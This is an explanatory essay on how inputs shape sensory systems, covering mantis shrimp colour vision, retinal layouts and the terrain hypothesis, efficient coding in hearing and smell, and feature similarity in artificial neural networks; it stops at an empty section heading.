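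In *A Different Form of Color Vision in Mantis Shrimp* (2014), Thoen and colleagues tested how well mantis shrimps tell colours apart. They trained the animals to associate one colour with food and then offered it beside another. The animals generally failed when the wavelengths were less than about 12 to 25 nanometres apart, whereas people can often distinguish wavelengths only a few nanometres apart. Twelve receptor types feeding ordinary opponent channels should distinguish much closer wavelengths than the animals did. Thoen and colleagues proposed that a mantis shrimp scans its eyes across an object and recognises the colour from the pattern of receptors that respond, without comparing them in opponent pairs.

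The number of colour receptors an animal has may depend on where it processes colour. In *Evolution of neural computations*, Zaidi, Marshall and colleagues (2014) argue that mantis shrimps decode colour near the start of the visual pathway, while primates decode it later, in the brain. They also found a parallel between the two methods at the stage where decoding takes place. A mantis shrimp may thus use many narrow receptors for work that a primate does with three broad ones and a large cortex. This resembles the trade-off in the networks of Lindsey and colleagues, where a shallower simulated brain led the retina to do more of the sorting.

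Input could still matter if narrow receptors help the animal recognise colours as the light changes, a proposal mentioned in *Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans*. A very narrow receptor's response is close to the brightness of the light at one wavelength multiplied by the object's reflectance there. If the water removes half of the light at that wavelength, the response to every object halves, and the receptor can correct for this by doubling its sensitivity. A broad receptor can't correct as exactly, because the water's effect on its response depends on each object's spectrum. The proposal remains untested, and the paper notes that no known task in nature requires 12 dimensions of colour. Even if correct, the proposal wouldn't explain why reef fish, which face the same changes in light, have not evolved similar receptors.

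Mantis shrimps may recognise objects mainly by something other than colour, since *Mantis shrimp identify an object by its shape rather than its color* reports that shape takes priority. The claim that they lack opponent processing is also less secure now. *Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system of stomatopod* reports signs that they compare signals from different receptors, although it describes the reason for having so many receptors as unclear. Opponent processing would make mantis shrimps more like other animals in how they combine colours, but the light on the reef would still not explain why they need 12 receptors to do it. Their ancestors separated from those of other crustaceans about 400 million years ago, and fish on the same reefs inherited a very different eye.

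## Does the distribution of sharp sight follow the terrain?

Reef fish also differ in where they see most sharply. Some have one small patch of sharp sight, while others have a band of it along the horizon. Biologists have linked this difference to the terrain each fish sees. They can map where sight is sharpest by counting the ganglion cells in each part of a preserved retina.

### How density and eye size limit acuity

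To resolve a pattern of stripes, an eye needs at least two ganglion cells for each cycle, one for the light stripe and one for the dark. If there are *D* cells in a square millimetre of retina, a row one millimetre long contains about √*D*. The size of the eye determines how much retina each degree of the scene covers. If the optical centre of the lens is *f* millimetres from the retina, one degree covers π*f*/180 millimetres. The finest pattern the eye can resolve, in cycles per degree, is therefore

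$$A = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\pi f}{180}\cdot\sqrt{D}.$$

*Seeing Picasso* reports a peak of 38,643 ganglion cells per square millimetre in a triggerfish, so a one-millimetre row has about 197 cells. If *f* is 4 millimetres, one degree covers 0.07 millimetres of retina and about 13.7 cells, which gives an acuity of 6.9 cycles per degree. The published estimate is 6.8. Most shallow-water reef fish fall between 4 and 27. The humbug damselfish has three quarters of the triggerfish's peak density, but *Dazzling damselfish* puts its acuity at 2.65. The lower density alone would reduce acuity by 13 per cent, so most of the difference must come from the damselfish's smaller eye.

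These figures are probably too high, because several types of ganglion cell cover the same point in the scene. *Emergence of foveal image sampling from learning to attend in visual scenes* (Cheung, Weiss and Olshausen, 2016) cites an estimate that the human eye takes only about 300,000 distinct samples of the image, a fifth of the number of ganglion cells the paper gives. Counting only a fifth of the cells would divide the calculated acuity by √5, or about 2.2.

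With a limited number of samples, an eye must trade sharpness against breadth of view. At the highest density the human lens can make use of, 300,000 samples would cover a patch only about five degrees across. Spread evenly over a field about 150 degrees across, they would be about a quarter of a degree apart, too far to read the largest letters on an eye chart. Most vertebrates instead concentrate their ganglion cells in part of the retina. In humans, density ranges from about 200 cells per square millimetre near the edge to 38,000 towards the centre.

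### Streaks, areas and foveas

*A Novel Method for Comparative Analysis of Retinal Specialization Traits* (Moore, Kamilar and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes three common layouts. The table's examples of streaks and areas come from *Orientation pinwheels in primary visual cortex of a highly visual marsupial*.

| Layout | Form | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Visual streak | A horizontal band of high cell density | Rabbits, sheep, plains kangaroos |
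| Area centralis | A round patch in which density rises towards the middle | Cats, tree kangaroos |
| Fovea | A pit with tightly packed photoreceptors, surrounded by dense ganglion cells | Monkeys, apes, humans, many birds |

Foveas are widespread among day-active vertebrates, but *Niche convergence suggests functionality of the nocturnal fovea* notes that among mammals, only tarsiers, monkeys, apes and humans have one. Many animals combine layouts. For example, some species with a streak also have a denser patch within it for seeing straight ahead.

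The boundaries between the layouts are blurred. Moore, Kamilar and colleagues measured published maps of ganglion cell density from 88 vertebrate species. A statistical method using those measurements identified the layout correctly in about four out of five cases.

### The terrain hypothesis

In 1977 Abbie Hughes proposed that the arrangement of cells across the retina reflects the symmetry of an animal's surroundings. According to this terrain hypothesis, open ground with a visible horizon favours a streak, and enclosed habitats such as forests favour a round area.

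A visible horizon might affect where an animal needs sharp sight. If an animal's eyes are 1 metre above flat ground, a point on the ground 10 metres away appears 5.7 degrees below the horizon, and one 100 metres away appears 0.6 degrees below it. All the ground beyond 10 metres therefore fits into a band less than 6 degrees high. Distant objects also look small, so the animal most needs fine detail in a thin horizontal strip of the scene. In a forest, trunks and leaves hide the horizon, and a distant object can appear at almost any height.

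Kangaroos fit the hypothesis well, since plains kangaroos have streaks and tree kangaroos have central areas. But this is only one comparison, and the two groups also differ in which way their eyes face.

### Fish on the Great Barrier Reef

Shaun Collin and John Pettigrew tested the hypothesis on reef fish around Heron Island in Australia. They flattened and stained the retinas, counted the cells and mapped their density. They also watched the fish while snorkelling and diving to judge what each species could see.

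The first of their two papers, *Retinal topography in reef teleosts* (1988), covered five species with round areas and poorly developed streaks. Peak density ranged from 4,000 to 47,000 cells per square millimetre. Judging by their behaviour, the species without a streak seemed to have an interrupted view of the line where sand meets water. In *Mapping the Visual World of Fishes* (2015), Pettigrew and Collin describe a surprisingly close match between retina and habitat across both papers. Every species with a long streak lived where it had a clear view of the bottom. Fish from enclosed places, such as predators that pounce from holes in the rock, had round areas.

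The reef fish are good evidence that retinal layout varies with way of life, but weaker evidence that the view causes this variation. Collin and Pettigrew inferred the view from the fishes' habitat and behaviour rather than measuring images, and they did not adjust for ancestry. Habitat and behaviour also varied together, since a fish that ambushes prey from a hole hunts differently from one that searches open sand.

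Later studies of fish often explain a streak by what the animal needs to watch. The triggerfish has a streak and lives on open sand, as Hughes would predict, but it also watches for predators while it searches for food. Anemonefish live close to an anemone, and *A detailed investigation of the visual system and visual ecology* suggests that their streak helps them spot intruders without leaving the anemone. Cell counts can also vary between studies of the same species. An earlier map of the triggerfish retina showed only a partial streak and substantially different cell densities.

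### Exceptions on land

Coimbra, Pettigrew and colleagues (2017) found support for the hypothesis among eight species of African fruit bat. Those that roost in the open have a pronounced streak, and those that roost in more enclosed places have a weaker one. In other groups, terrain is a poor guide:

- The collared peccary, a pig-like animal, lives throughout the Amazon rainforest but has a streak. *Ganglion cells and displaced amacrine cells density in the retina* describes a similar layout in the wild pig, which suggests that the peccary may have inherited it.
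- Two South American rodents that live underground have well-developed streaks, according to *Selective binocular vision loss in two subterranean caviomorph rodents*. One is the cururo, which also has the opsin gradient that seems to suit an open sky.
- Nine of the ten snake species in *Exceptional Visual‐Opsin Coexpression and Phenotypic Diversity in Outer‐Retinal Photoreceptors of Caenophidian Snakes* have a streak of photoreceptors. One of the clearest belongs to the parrot snake, which lives in trees.
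- Desert fruit flies have a wider field of view than their relatives, as the hypothesis predicts, but *Acuity and summation strategies differ in vinegar and desert fruit flies* found no streak. Both kinds of fly are active at twilight, when the horizon may be less useful.

Ancestry also seems to matter in Australian dragon lizards. *Retinal topography and microhabitat diversity in a group of dragon lizards* (2020) compared three species that shelter in burrows with three that shelter in rock crevices. All six have both a central fovea and a streak. One burrowing species changed how it uses burrows as it evolved, and its retina is more like those of the rock-dwellers than those of the other burrowers. But shelter may be a poor measure of terrain, because a lizard in a rock crevice can still look out over open ground.

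### Mammals compared on a family tree

Related species are not independent, so a list of successes and failures can't show how often terrain predicts retinal layout. To account for this, Kopania and Clark (2025), in *Mammalian retinal specializations for high acuity vision*, placed the retinal layouts of 82 mammal species on a family tree. They compared a model in which lineages gain and lose a streak at rates that depend on habitat with one in which the rates don't. The likelihood ratio measures how much better the habitat-dependent model fits the species alive today. The *p*-value, which they corrected for the number of tests, is the probability of a ratio at least that large if streaks and habitat evolved independently.

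| Prediction | Likelihood ratio | Corrected *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals that find food on the ground have a streak | 15.9 | 0.003 |
| Ground-feeding herbivores under 100 kg have only a streak | 9.2 | 0.049 |
| Mammals of grassland, savannah, desert or tundra have a streak | 8.2 | 0.056 |
| Predators that hunt in trees or the sea have an area centralis | 6.5 | 0.096 |
| Predators have an area centralis | 4.0 | 0.185 |

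Kopania and Clark conclude that streaks go with habitats where the horizon dominates the view. But their strongest result uses feeding on the ground as a stand-in for such a habitat, and the peccary feeds on the ground in a rainforest. The association with open habitat itself, which is closer to what Hughes proposed, narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.056). The association with small herbivores narrowly passed it (p = 0.049), but disappeared when only species that eat nothing but plants were counted as herbivores. The difference between these two p-values is too small to favour one explanation over the other.

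The direction of the eye sockets was a clearer influence. After adjusting for ancestry and body mass, Kopania and Clark found that the 11 species with only a streak had more side-facing eyes than the 22 with only an area centralis or a fovea. Among 26 species with an area or a fovea, those with more side-facing eyes had this region closer to the temple, where it receives light from in front of the animal. The position of sharp sight on the retina therefore partly compensates for the direction of the sockets.

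Across 88 species, predators did not have significantly more forward-facing eyes than other mammals once Kopania and Clark had adjusted for ancestry and body mass, contrary to what textbooks often suggest. They did not adjust for mass when they tested the link between habitat and streaks, so body size could still explain part of it. Larger animals have bigger eyes and usually see the ground from higher up.

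### Predators, prey and moving eyes

Grazing animals need little acuity to find grass, but they benefit from seeing a predator early, whichever side it comes from. A horizontal streak of sharp sight, combined with side-facing eyes, lets them watch most of the horizon at once. This explanation and the terrain hypothesis predict the same layout for grazing animals on plains, because predators there usually appear near the horizon. To tell the two explanations apart, biologists would need to study species that live on open ground but face few predators, or species that face many predators in dense cover.

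Hunting style can predict the layout of sharp sight where terrain doesn't. Moore, Kamilar and colleagues describe earlier work on falcons and their relatives, which found two foveas in each eye in species that hunt live prey and one in species that eat carrion. Both kinds of bird can search the same open country, but catching moving prey requires more from the eye. *What Drives Bird Vision?* argues that controlling the bill and detecting predators have shaped bird vision more than flight has.

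An animal that can turn its gaze doesn't need sharp sight everywhere. Moore, Tyrrell and colleagues (2017), in *Does retinal configuration make the head and eyes of foveate birds move?*, studied 29 bird species with a single fovea. They measured how steeply ganglion cell density rises from the edge of the retina to the fovea, how far the eyes can turn and how often the head moves. After adjusting for ancestry, they found that the eyes turned further in species with a steeper rise, and steepness explained about a third of the variation. Body size is an unlikely cause, because steepness was unrelated to eye length. The link with head movement was weaker and appeared in only one of the four directions they measured across the retina.

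Moore, Tyrrell and colleagues suggest that birds with a smaller region of sharp sight have to move it more. The causation could also be reversed, with mobile eyes allowing a bird to manage with a smaller region. The study included only species with a fovea, so it can't test whether terrain affects the presence of one.

### A network that learned where to put its samples

Cheung and colleagues could directly change the ability to move. They built a network with an artificial retina of 144 sampling points, initially arranged in an even 12-by-12 grid. Each point took a weighted average of the pixels around it, giving the nearest pixels the most weight. Training could change each point's position and the width of the patch it averaged.

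The network's task was to identify a handwritten digit in an image 100 pixels square, among up to 20 fragments of other digits. It had four glimpses of each image and could move the whole array between them. Training penalised errors after every glimpse, so it paid to recognise the digit quickly. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions:

| Version | Final layout | Errors, digits of one size | Errors, digits of varied sizes |
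|---|---|---|---|
| Can shift its gaze, but the layout can't change | Even grid | 11.8% | 31.9% |
| Can shift its gaze and learn a layout | Dense centre and sparse edge | 5.1% | 24.4% |
| Can also zoom | Nearly even | 4.0% | 24.1% |

The second version developed something like a fovea. Its sampling points were small and close together in the middle, and larger and further apart towards the edge. The large outer points helped it find the digit, and it then moved the dense centre onto the digit to identify it. The third version could shrink the whole array to fit the digit, so a permanent dense patch was of little use.

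The digit was equally likely to appear anywhere, so the images did not favour sharp sight in the centre. The images and the task were the same with and without zoom, so the difference in layout came from whether the network could zoom its artificial eye. Photographs of a habitat are therefore an incomplete guide to the best retina for it, because the best layout also depends on what the eye can do.

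The images did have some effect. Without zoom, the contrast between centre and edge became stronger when the digits varied in size. The effect of zooming can also be attributed to the input, because zooming changes the signals that reach the sampling points even if the images stay the same. But the input then depends partly on the animal's own actions. Sedigh-Sarvestani and Fitzpatrick give the example of primates, which often face each other when they call, so faces tend to fall in the centre of their view.

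Cheung and colleagues used simple artificial images and left natural scenes for later work. Their network can also zoom in a way no animal can. More recent systems, such as those in *Why We Look Where We Look* (2026) and *FoAViS* (2026), have a built-in fovea and learn where to point it, so they don't test why a fovea would develop.

The experiment also didn't test the terrain hypothesis, because the digits didn't tend to appear at any particular height in the image. If they had always appeared along one horizontal line, the hypothesis would predict a streak in a network that couldn't move its gaze. A network that could move its gaze might do just as well by scanning a small dense patch along the line.

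## Do hearing and smell depend on their inputs in the same way?

Comparisons between eyes rarely isolate the effect of input. Studies of hearing and smell come closer because researchers can train the same model of the ear on different collections of sound and raise genetically identical mice with and without an extra smell.

### One learning rule, several kinds of sound

The cochlea, a coiled tube in the inner ear, separates sound by frequency. Each auditory nerve fibre responds to a limited range of frequencies, called its bandwidth, which is generally wider for fibres that prefer higher frequencies (DeWeese and Zador, *Efficiency measures*, 2006). In 2002 Michael Lewicki tested whether an efficient code for natural sounds would have the same pattern.

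Lewicki used independent component analysis, a method that looks for filters whose outputs are as independent of each other as possible. It cuts a recording into short blocks of equal length. If **x** lists the sound pressures in a block and each row of a matrix *W* is a filter, the outputs are **u** = *W***x**. In its usual form, the method chooses the filters that maximise

$$\Big\langle \sum_i \log p(u_i) \Big\rangle + \log|\det W|,$$

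where *p* is a probability distribution with a sharp peak at zero. The first term favours outputs that are usually close to zero and occasionally large. The second prevents the method from simply shrinking every filter to nothing. The result is a sparse code, which describes each sound with only a few active filters.

The best filters depend on the sounds. A snapping twig makes a very short noise that contains many frequencies, so one brief filter with a wide bandwidth can describe it. An animal call holds a few tones for some time, so long filters with narrow bandwidths suit it better. *The Efficient Coding of Speech* reports that Lewicki's method produced brief filters from sounds such as breaking branches and dripping water, and long, narrow-bandwidth filters from animal calls. Neither collection of sounds alone produced filters like those of the auditory nerve, but a mixture of the two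 did, and so did speech.

The difference shows in how quickly bandwidth grows with frequency *f*. If bandwidth is proportional to *f*<sup>1−β</sup>, then β is 1 in the ideal code for steady tones, where bandwidth is constant, and 0 in the ideal code for clicks, where bandwidth is proportional to frequency. *Fine-grained statistical structure of speech* gives a β of about 0.6 for the inner ears of mammals and 0.7 to 0.8 for filters learned from speech. The table applies these values to hypothetical filters with a bandwidth of 200 Hz at 1,000 Hz.

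| Filters | β | Bandwidth at 4,000 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal for steady tones | 1 | 200 Hz |
| Learned from speech | 0.7 to 0.8 | 264 to 303 Hz |
| Inner ears of mammals | 0.6 | 348 Hz |
| Ideal for clicks | 0 | 800 Hz |

Lewicki kept the learning rule and objective the same, so the sounds must have caused the differences between the learned filters. It is less certain that natural sounds shaped real ears. Nobody knows what mixture of sounds the ancestors of today's mammals heard, and a researcher who chooses the mixture has some freedom to make the filters fit those of real ears. Speech is a fairer test because researchers don't choose its balance of tones and clicks.

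### A code made of spikes

Cutting sound into blocks is artificial, because a click can fall across the boundary between two of them. Smith and Lewicki (2006), in *Efficient auditory coding*, instead described sound as a series of events that can start at any time. They had explained the method in an earlier conference paper, *Learning efficient auditory codes using spikes predicts cochlear filters*. The sound *x*(*t*) is

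$$x(t) = \sum_m \sum_i s_i^m\, \phi_m(t - \tau_i^m) + \varepsilon(t).$$

Each φ<sub>m</sub> is a short waveform called a kernel. The *i*th time that kernel *m* occurs, it starts at time τ and has strength *s*. The term ε is whatever the kernels don't describe. Smith and Lewicki treat each occurrence as a burst of spikes from a small group of nerve fibres.

Training alternates between two steps:

1. The program finds the kernel and starting time that best match the sound, records them and subtracts the kernel. It repeats this on what remains until no match exceeds a threshold.
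2. It adjusts each kernel to reduce the error left at the times when that kernel occurred. Kernels can also become longer or shorter.

In the conference paper, Smith and Lewicki started with 30 kernels of random noise and trained them on recorded English sentences. The trained kernels began abruptly and faded gradually, as the responses of cat auditory nerve fibres do. Twenty-five of them had a correlation above 0.8 with a cat fibre, and the other five were above 0.5. The method favoured high correlations, because Smith and Lewicki paired each kernel with the fibre it most resembled and aligned the two by hand. Bandwidth also increased with frequency at about the same rate in the kernels as in the cat fibres, and this match across the whole population is more convincing than the individual pairings.

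The 2006 paper found similar matches for both speech and natural sounds. According to Zhang's 2018 lecture on the paper, also titled *Efficient auditory coding*, the natural sounds were animal calls, brief noises such as cracking twigs, and continuous ones such as rain. Training from different random starting points gave similar kernels.

The learned features depended on the form of the code as well as on the sounds. Lewicki's block method had also learned from speech, but its filters lacked the abrupt start and gradual fade. Which code was more efficient depended on the accuracy required. At 10 to 20 kilobits per second, the spike code reproduced speech about twice as faithfully as two standard engineering methods, but above 60 kilobits per second the standard methods did much better.

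### English in a cat's ear

Cats' auditory nerve fibres suit English speech, but cats did not evolve to understand English, so something else must explain the match. Smith and Lewicki suggest that speech may have adapted to the mammalian ear, much as flower colours may have adapted to the eyes of bees. Speech could also resemble other natural sounds. Innovations Report's *Scientists show brain uses optimal code for sound* compares vowels to cat calls and consonants to rocks hitting one another. The match alone does not show which explanation is right.

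Stilp and Assgari pointed out in *Does the Auditory System Efficiently Code All Languages Or Just American English?* (2015) that the original speech result came from American English alone. In *Languages across the world are efficiently coded by the auditory system* (2015), they repeated the analysis with 14 languages and concluded that the result was general.

Echoes pose a more serious challenge. *Revisiting efficient coding of natural sounds in the environment* (Terashima and Furukawa, 2018) reproduced the match between learned filters and auditory nerve fibres using clean recordings of voices. With voices recorded in natural surroundings, the learned filters had much narrower bandwidths than the fibres. Adding simulated echoes to clean recordings had the same effect. Ears normally receive speech with echoes, so the more realistic input gave a worse match. The paper's title raises the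 possibility that ears are optimised for particular tasks instead.

Comparisons between species do not settle the question. Terashima and Furukawa note that the sharpness of tuning follows a similar pattern across mammals. Mammals live among different sounds, so either those sounds have similar statistics or the inherited structure of the cochlea limits how much tuning can vary. Humans may be an exception, as *Fine-grained statistical structure of speech* describes growing but disputed evidence that human ears are more sharply tuned than those of other mammals. If they are, a match between speech and the tuning of cat ears is a poor guide to how well speech suits human ears.

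Further along the auditory pathway, neurons adjust to the current sound. Lesica and Grothe (2008), in *Efficient Temporal Processing of Naturalistic Sounds*, recorded from the midbrain while playing animal calls with and without background noise. Within a few hundred milliseconds of the noise starting, neurons switched from favouring a middle range of fluctuation speeds to favouring slow fluctuations. This shift happens far too quickly to be caused by evolution or growth. It resembles the best retinal filter in dim light, which also gives up fine detail when noise is high.

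### How many neurons each smell receptor needs

In these comparisons, the model ears learned but the cats' ears did not change. Smell allows a more direct test because mammals replace the sensory neurons in their noses every few weeks. Each neuron usually has one type of receptor, and a mouse has more than a thousand types. A receptor responds to many odorants (smelly molecules), and an odorant activates many receptors. Some receptor types are far more common than others.

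Teşileanu, Cocco and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptation of olfactory receptor abundances for efficient coding*, calculated how many neurons of each type would convey the most information. Neurons of the same type send their signals to the same small clusters in the brain, called glomeruli. In the model, the combined response of type *a* is

$$r_a = K_a \sum_i S_{ai}\, c_i + \sqrt{K_a}\,\eta_a,$$

where *K*<sub>a</sub> is the number of neurons, *c*<sub>i</sub> the concentration of odorant *i*, *S*<sub>ai</sub> the receptor's sensitivity to it and η<sub>a</sub> the noise in one neuron. A hundred neurons give 100 times the signal of one but only ten times the noise.

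Teşileanu and colleagues then maximised the information in all the responses while keeping the total number of neurons, *K*<sub>tot</sub>, fixed. If there are *M* receptor types and plenty of neurons, the best number of each type is approximately

$$K_a \approx \frac{K_{\text{tot}}}{M} - \left(\frac{\sigma_a^2}{v_a} - \text{average of } \frac{\sigma^2}{v} \text{ over all types}\right).$$

Here σ<sub>a</sub>² is the noise variance of one neuron, and *v*<sub>a</sub> is the part of the variance in its signal that the other types' signals cannot predict. A receptor type should therefore be rare if its signal hardly varies or if other types provide the same information.

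The same new odorant can make a receptor type rarer or more common, depending on the usual smells. As an invented example, suppose a nose has 100 neurons and two receptor types, A and B, and each neuron's noise has a variance of 1. The usual smells produce independent signals with a variance of 0.05 in A and 0.02 in B, and the best split is 65 neurons of type A and 35 of type B. A new odorant then affects both types equally, adding 0.05 to the variance of each signal and to their covariance. The best split becomes about 53 to 47, so type A should become rarer even though its neurons are more active. If the two original variances had been swapped, the same odorant would have raised the best number of A neurons from 35 to about 47.

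The best mix of receptor types also depends on the total number of neurons. In the original example, a nose with 30 neurons or fewer should use only type A. Teşileanu and colleagues simulated 24 fruit fly receptors in two environments, each with ten different odorants whose concentrations varied greatly. With 40,000 neurons, the best number of neurons for each receptor type barely differed between the environments, but with 100, some types were almost absent in one environment and common in the other.

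The model also predicts that animals with more smell neurons should use more receptor types. Teşileanu and colleagues found that, across several mammals, species with more estimated neurons generally had more working receptor genes. But they fitted a simple line to the data across species, and they estimated the number of neurons from the area of the smell tissue and body size.

### Mice with scented water

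Teşileanu and colleagues compared their predictions with an experiment in *Variation in olfactory neuron repertoires is genetically controlled and environmentally modulated* (Ibarra-Soria, Nakahara and colleagues, 2017). Ibarra-Soria's team added four odorants to the drinking water of genetically similar mice from birth and used the RNA from each receptor gene to estimate how many neurons had that receptor. For nine receptors they also counted neurons under a microscope, and the two measures agreed closely.

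After 24 weeks, 36 receptor genes differed in activity between mice given scented water and mice given plain water. About half were more active in the scented-water mice and half less active. Seven of these genes, tested again in more mice, showed the same changes. In other mice that had scented water for four weeks and then plain water for six, none of the seven differed from normal. A constant smell from a scented cotton ball had no consistent effect on the seven genes.

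The model accounts for the last result, because a constant smell adds no variance and so conveys no new information. It also allows both increases and decreases, whereas a simple rule that active neurons live longer would mainly predict increases. Otherwise the match was only qualitative. The simulation used randomly generated environments and 59 mouse and human receptors, while the experiment measured 1,115 mouse receptor types. The most common receptors changed little in both, but the model did not predict which receptors the four odorants would make more or less common. To test whether it can, researchers would have to measure the smells in the cages and how strongly each receptor responds to them.

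A change in RNA may not always mean a change in the number of neurons. Flores Horgue, Assens and colleagues found in *Transcriptional adaptation of olfactory sensory neurons to GPCR identity and activity* (2022) that exposure to odorants changes gene activity within mouse smell neurons. *Wider Than the Sky* describes a study by Tsukahara and colleagues in which about 45 per cent of neuron types changed their pattern of gene activity depending on the smells around them. A nose could therefore adapt by changing how its neurons respond as well as how many it has of each type. Teşileanu and colleagues call for experiments that count neurons and measure how much receptor each one makes.

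Ibarra-Soria and colleagues found that inheritance affected how common each smell receptor was much more than exposure to smells did. They transferred embryos of two mouse strains to similar mothers. Because the strains smell different, they then placed one newborn from each strain in a litter of the other. At ten weeks, the expression of 507 receptor genes differed between the strains, while only two differed according to the litter. In another experiment, they replaced the gene sequence for the most common receptor with the sequence for the receptor ranked 334th. The replacement became the most common receptor, with 47 times its usual number of neurons. The DNA around a receptor gene therefore largely determines how common the receptor is, whatever it detects. Evolution could still have adjusted that DNA to typical smells, but these experiments do not test this.

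The consequences of a smell may matter as well as its statistics. *Possible Use of Phytochemicals for Recovery from COVID-19-Induced Anosmia and Ageusia* describes mice trained to recognise acetophenone, one of the four odorants in the scented water. Training with electric shocks or cocaine increased the number of neurons with a receptor for it and enlarged their glomeruli. Exposure without reward or punishment did not change the size of the glomeruli. This makes the scented water experiment harder to interpret. The smell varied over time, as the model requires, but it also signalled water, because the mice smelled the odorants whenever they went to drink. Giving mice brief puffs of scent unrelated to food or drink would separate the two explanations.

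### The same layout in flies and mice

In flies, mice and ants, most smell neurons have one receptor type, and neurons with the same receptor type connect to the same glomeruli. Insects and mammals evolved this arrangement separately, through different genetic mechanisms. In *Convergent motifs of early olfactory processing are recapitulated by layer-wise efficient coding* (2025), Fernández del Castillo, Pashakhanloo and colleagues asked whether maximising information could explain it. They optimised the receptors' sensitivities, then the choice of receptors in each neuron, and finally the connections to glomeruli. The model reproduced several features of the arrangement, although its first stage assumed one receptor type per neuron.

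The simulated smells were mixtures of mostly rare odorants, not measurements from the habitats of flies or mice. Broad properties of smells may therefore be enough to favour a common layout, even if the exact odorants differ. This makes input and inherited structure harder to separate, because the input may have helped shape the structure over a much longer period.

The model gives common odorants the widest range of detectable concentrations, but Fernández del Castillo and colleagues note that a rare toxin or pheromone may matter more, like the hawk in the earlier mouse example. In the mosquito *Aedes aegypti*, some smell neurons have several receptor types instead of the usual one. Measuring the odours that mosquitoes and flies encounter could help show whether those odours explain the difference.

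## In artificial networks, do data or architecture decide which features are shared?

The smells that shaped a mosquito's olfactory system are hard to reconstruct, but researchers can choose the data that an artificial network is trained on. They can change either the data or the architecture while keeping the other fixed, then check whether the trained networks still share features. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they measure sharing in different ways.

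### Measuring how alike two networks are

Networks trained separately seldom have matching units. One network may have a unit for dogs' heads while another spreads the same information over a dozen units, and their layers may differ in size. Most similarity measures avoid this problem by comparing how the networks group images. Researchers show both networks the same images and find which ones produce similar activity in each network. The more the two groupings agree, the more alike the representations are.

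A popular measure of this kind is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let *X* be a table with a row for each image and a column for each unit of one network, and let *Y* be the same table for the other network. After subtracting each unit's average response,

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F\; \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}.$$

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If no unit in one network correlates with any unit in the other, every entry of *Y*<sup>⊤</sup>*X* is zero, and so is CKA. If the similarities between images are exactly the same in both networks, CKA is 1, even if one network has more units.

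CKA gives most weight to whatever the networks represent most strongly. In an invented example, two networks with two units each process four pictures: a brightly lit dog facing left, a dimly lit dog facing right, a brightly lit car facing right and a dimly lit car facing left. One unit in each network responds positively to dogs and negatively to cars. The other unit separates bright from dim in the first network, and left-facing from right-facing in the second. The networks therefore share one of their two features. If the shared unit has strength *s* and the other unit in each network has strength *p*, CKA is *s*⁴/(*s*⁴ + *p*⁴).

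| Strength of the shared unit | Strength of the other units | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.01 |

The networks have the same features in every row, yet the score runs from almost zero to almost perfect. According to *Representation Biases*, simple features tend to dominate the activity of real networks, even when the networks also represent complex ones weakly. Two networks could therefore score highly because both respond strongly to something simple, such as colour. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) lists other known faults of CKA. For example, the score can change when a network's behaviour does not, and some ratios of images to units push it close to its maximum.

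An alternative is to find each image's nearest neighbours in both networks and count how many of them the two networks share. This measure uses only the order of the distances, so a few extreme responses matter less. Linear predictivity instead fits weights that predict one network's units from the other's. It is less strict, because the weights can amplify a feature that is weak in the network used for prediction.

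The answer can depend on how similarity is measured. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 vision models, all trained on ImageNet, and grouped them into families with the same kind of architecture and training method. For each measure, the study took the difference between the average similarity within families and between families, then divided it by the spread of the scores. The result was 3.9 for CKA and about the same for a related measure that compares the distances between images. Linear predictivity separated the families less well. A researcher who used CKA would therefore conclude that architecture and training method clearly affect the representations of networks trained on the same data, but the effect would look smaller with linear predictivity.

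### Filters from different kinds of image

Researchers can avoid choosing test images by comparing the networks' weights instead. For *CNN Filter DB* (2022), Gavrikov and Keuper collected more than 1.4 billion filters, each a three-by-three grid of weights, from 647 convolutional networks. They sorted the networks' 71 training datasets into 16 visual categories, including natural scenes, medical scans, seismic data and astronomy. They scaled each filter so that its largest weight had an absolute value of one. They then used principal components analysis to find nine basic patterns that can be combined in different amounts to make any of the filters, and compared how much of each pattern the networks used.

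The 16 categories mostly had similar mixtures of patterns, whereas the mixtures should have differed if training data determined features at this scale. Differences between tasks were also small, except for one kind of network used in image generation. Individual image classifiers differed most in their first and last layers. The differences in the first layers were unexpected because engineers usually assume that early filters are interchangeable and leave them unchanged when adapting a network to new images.

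Medical images were the most obvious exception, but *Does Medical Imaging learn different Convolution Filters?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) traced the difference to architecture rather than to the images. It came from CompNet, an unusual design for separating brain from skull in scans, in which some layers had learned filters whose weights took only two values. Standard designs trained on medical images had much the same filters as the same designs trained on other images.

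Training data had some effect on networks of the same design. U-Net learned similar filters from medical scans and pictures of cars, but strikingly different ones from seismic data. The DenseNet that differed most from the others had trained on chest X-rays, but so had several of the others. Among these networks, filters varied more within one kind of image than between kinds. Each comparison involves only a few networks, and the original collection was also uneven, with more than half of its networks trained on ImageNet and only one model in the plant category.

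Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, had more control because they trained the networks themselves. They trained one family of convolutional networks on three collections of photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet). From the second layer onwards, nearly the same basic patterns appeared at every depth, in filters of three sizes and with all three collections. The patterns appeared even when Guth and Ménard gave the ImageNet photographs random labels, which carry no information about the categories, so the labels cannot be what produces the patterns.

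Guth and Ménard then fixed these basic patterns in advance and let training change only how each layer combined its channels. The networks kept most of their accuracy, so most of the useful learning must happen in the combinations. To compare the combinations, they rotated one network's activity to match the other's, because the order and mixture of units differ between networks. After this rotation, the combinations were also similar across datasets well beyond the first few layers, though less so than the basic patterns.

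These results suggest that networks of the same design learn similar small filters from a wide range of images, probably because neighbouring points tend to be alike in nearly all images. But a filter with nine weights cannot represent much, and networks can combine the same small patterns into very different detectors. Guth and Ménard's comparison of how networks combine these patterns is better evidence about larger features, but it covers only ordinary photographs.

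### Photographs, satellites and cells

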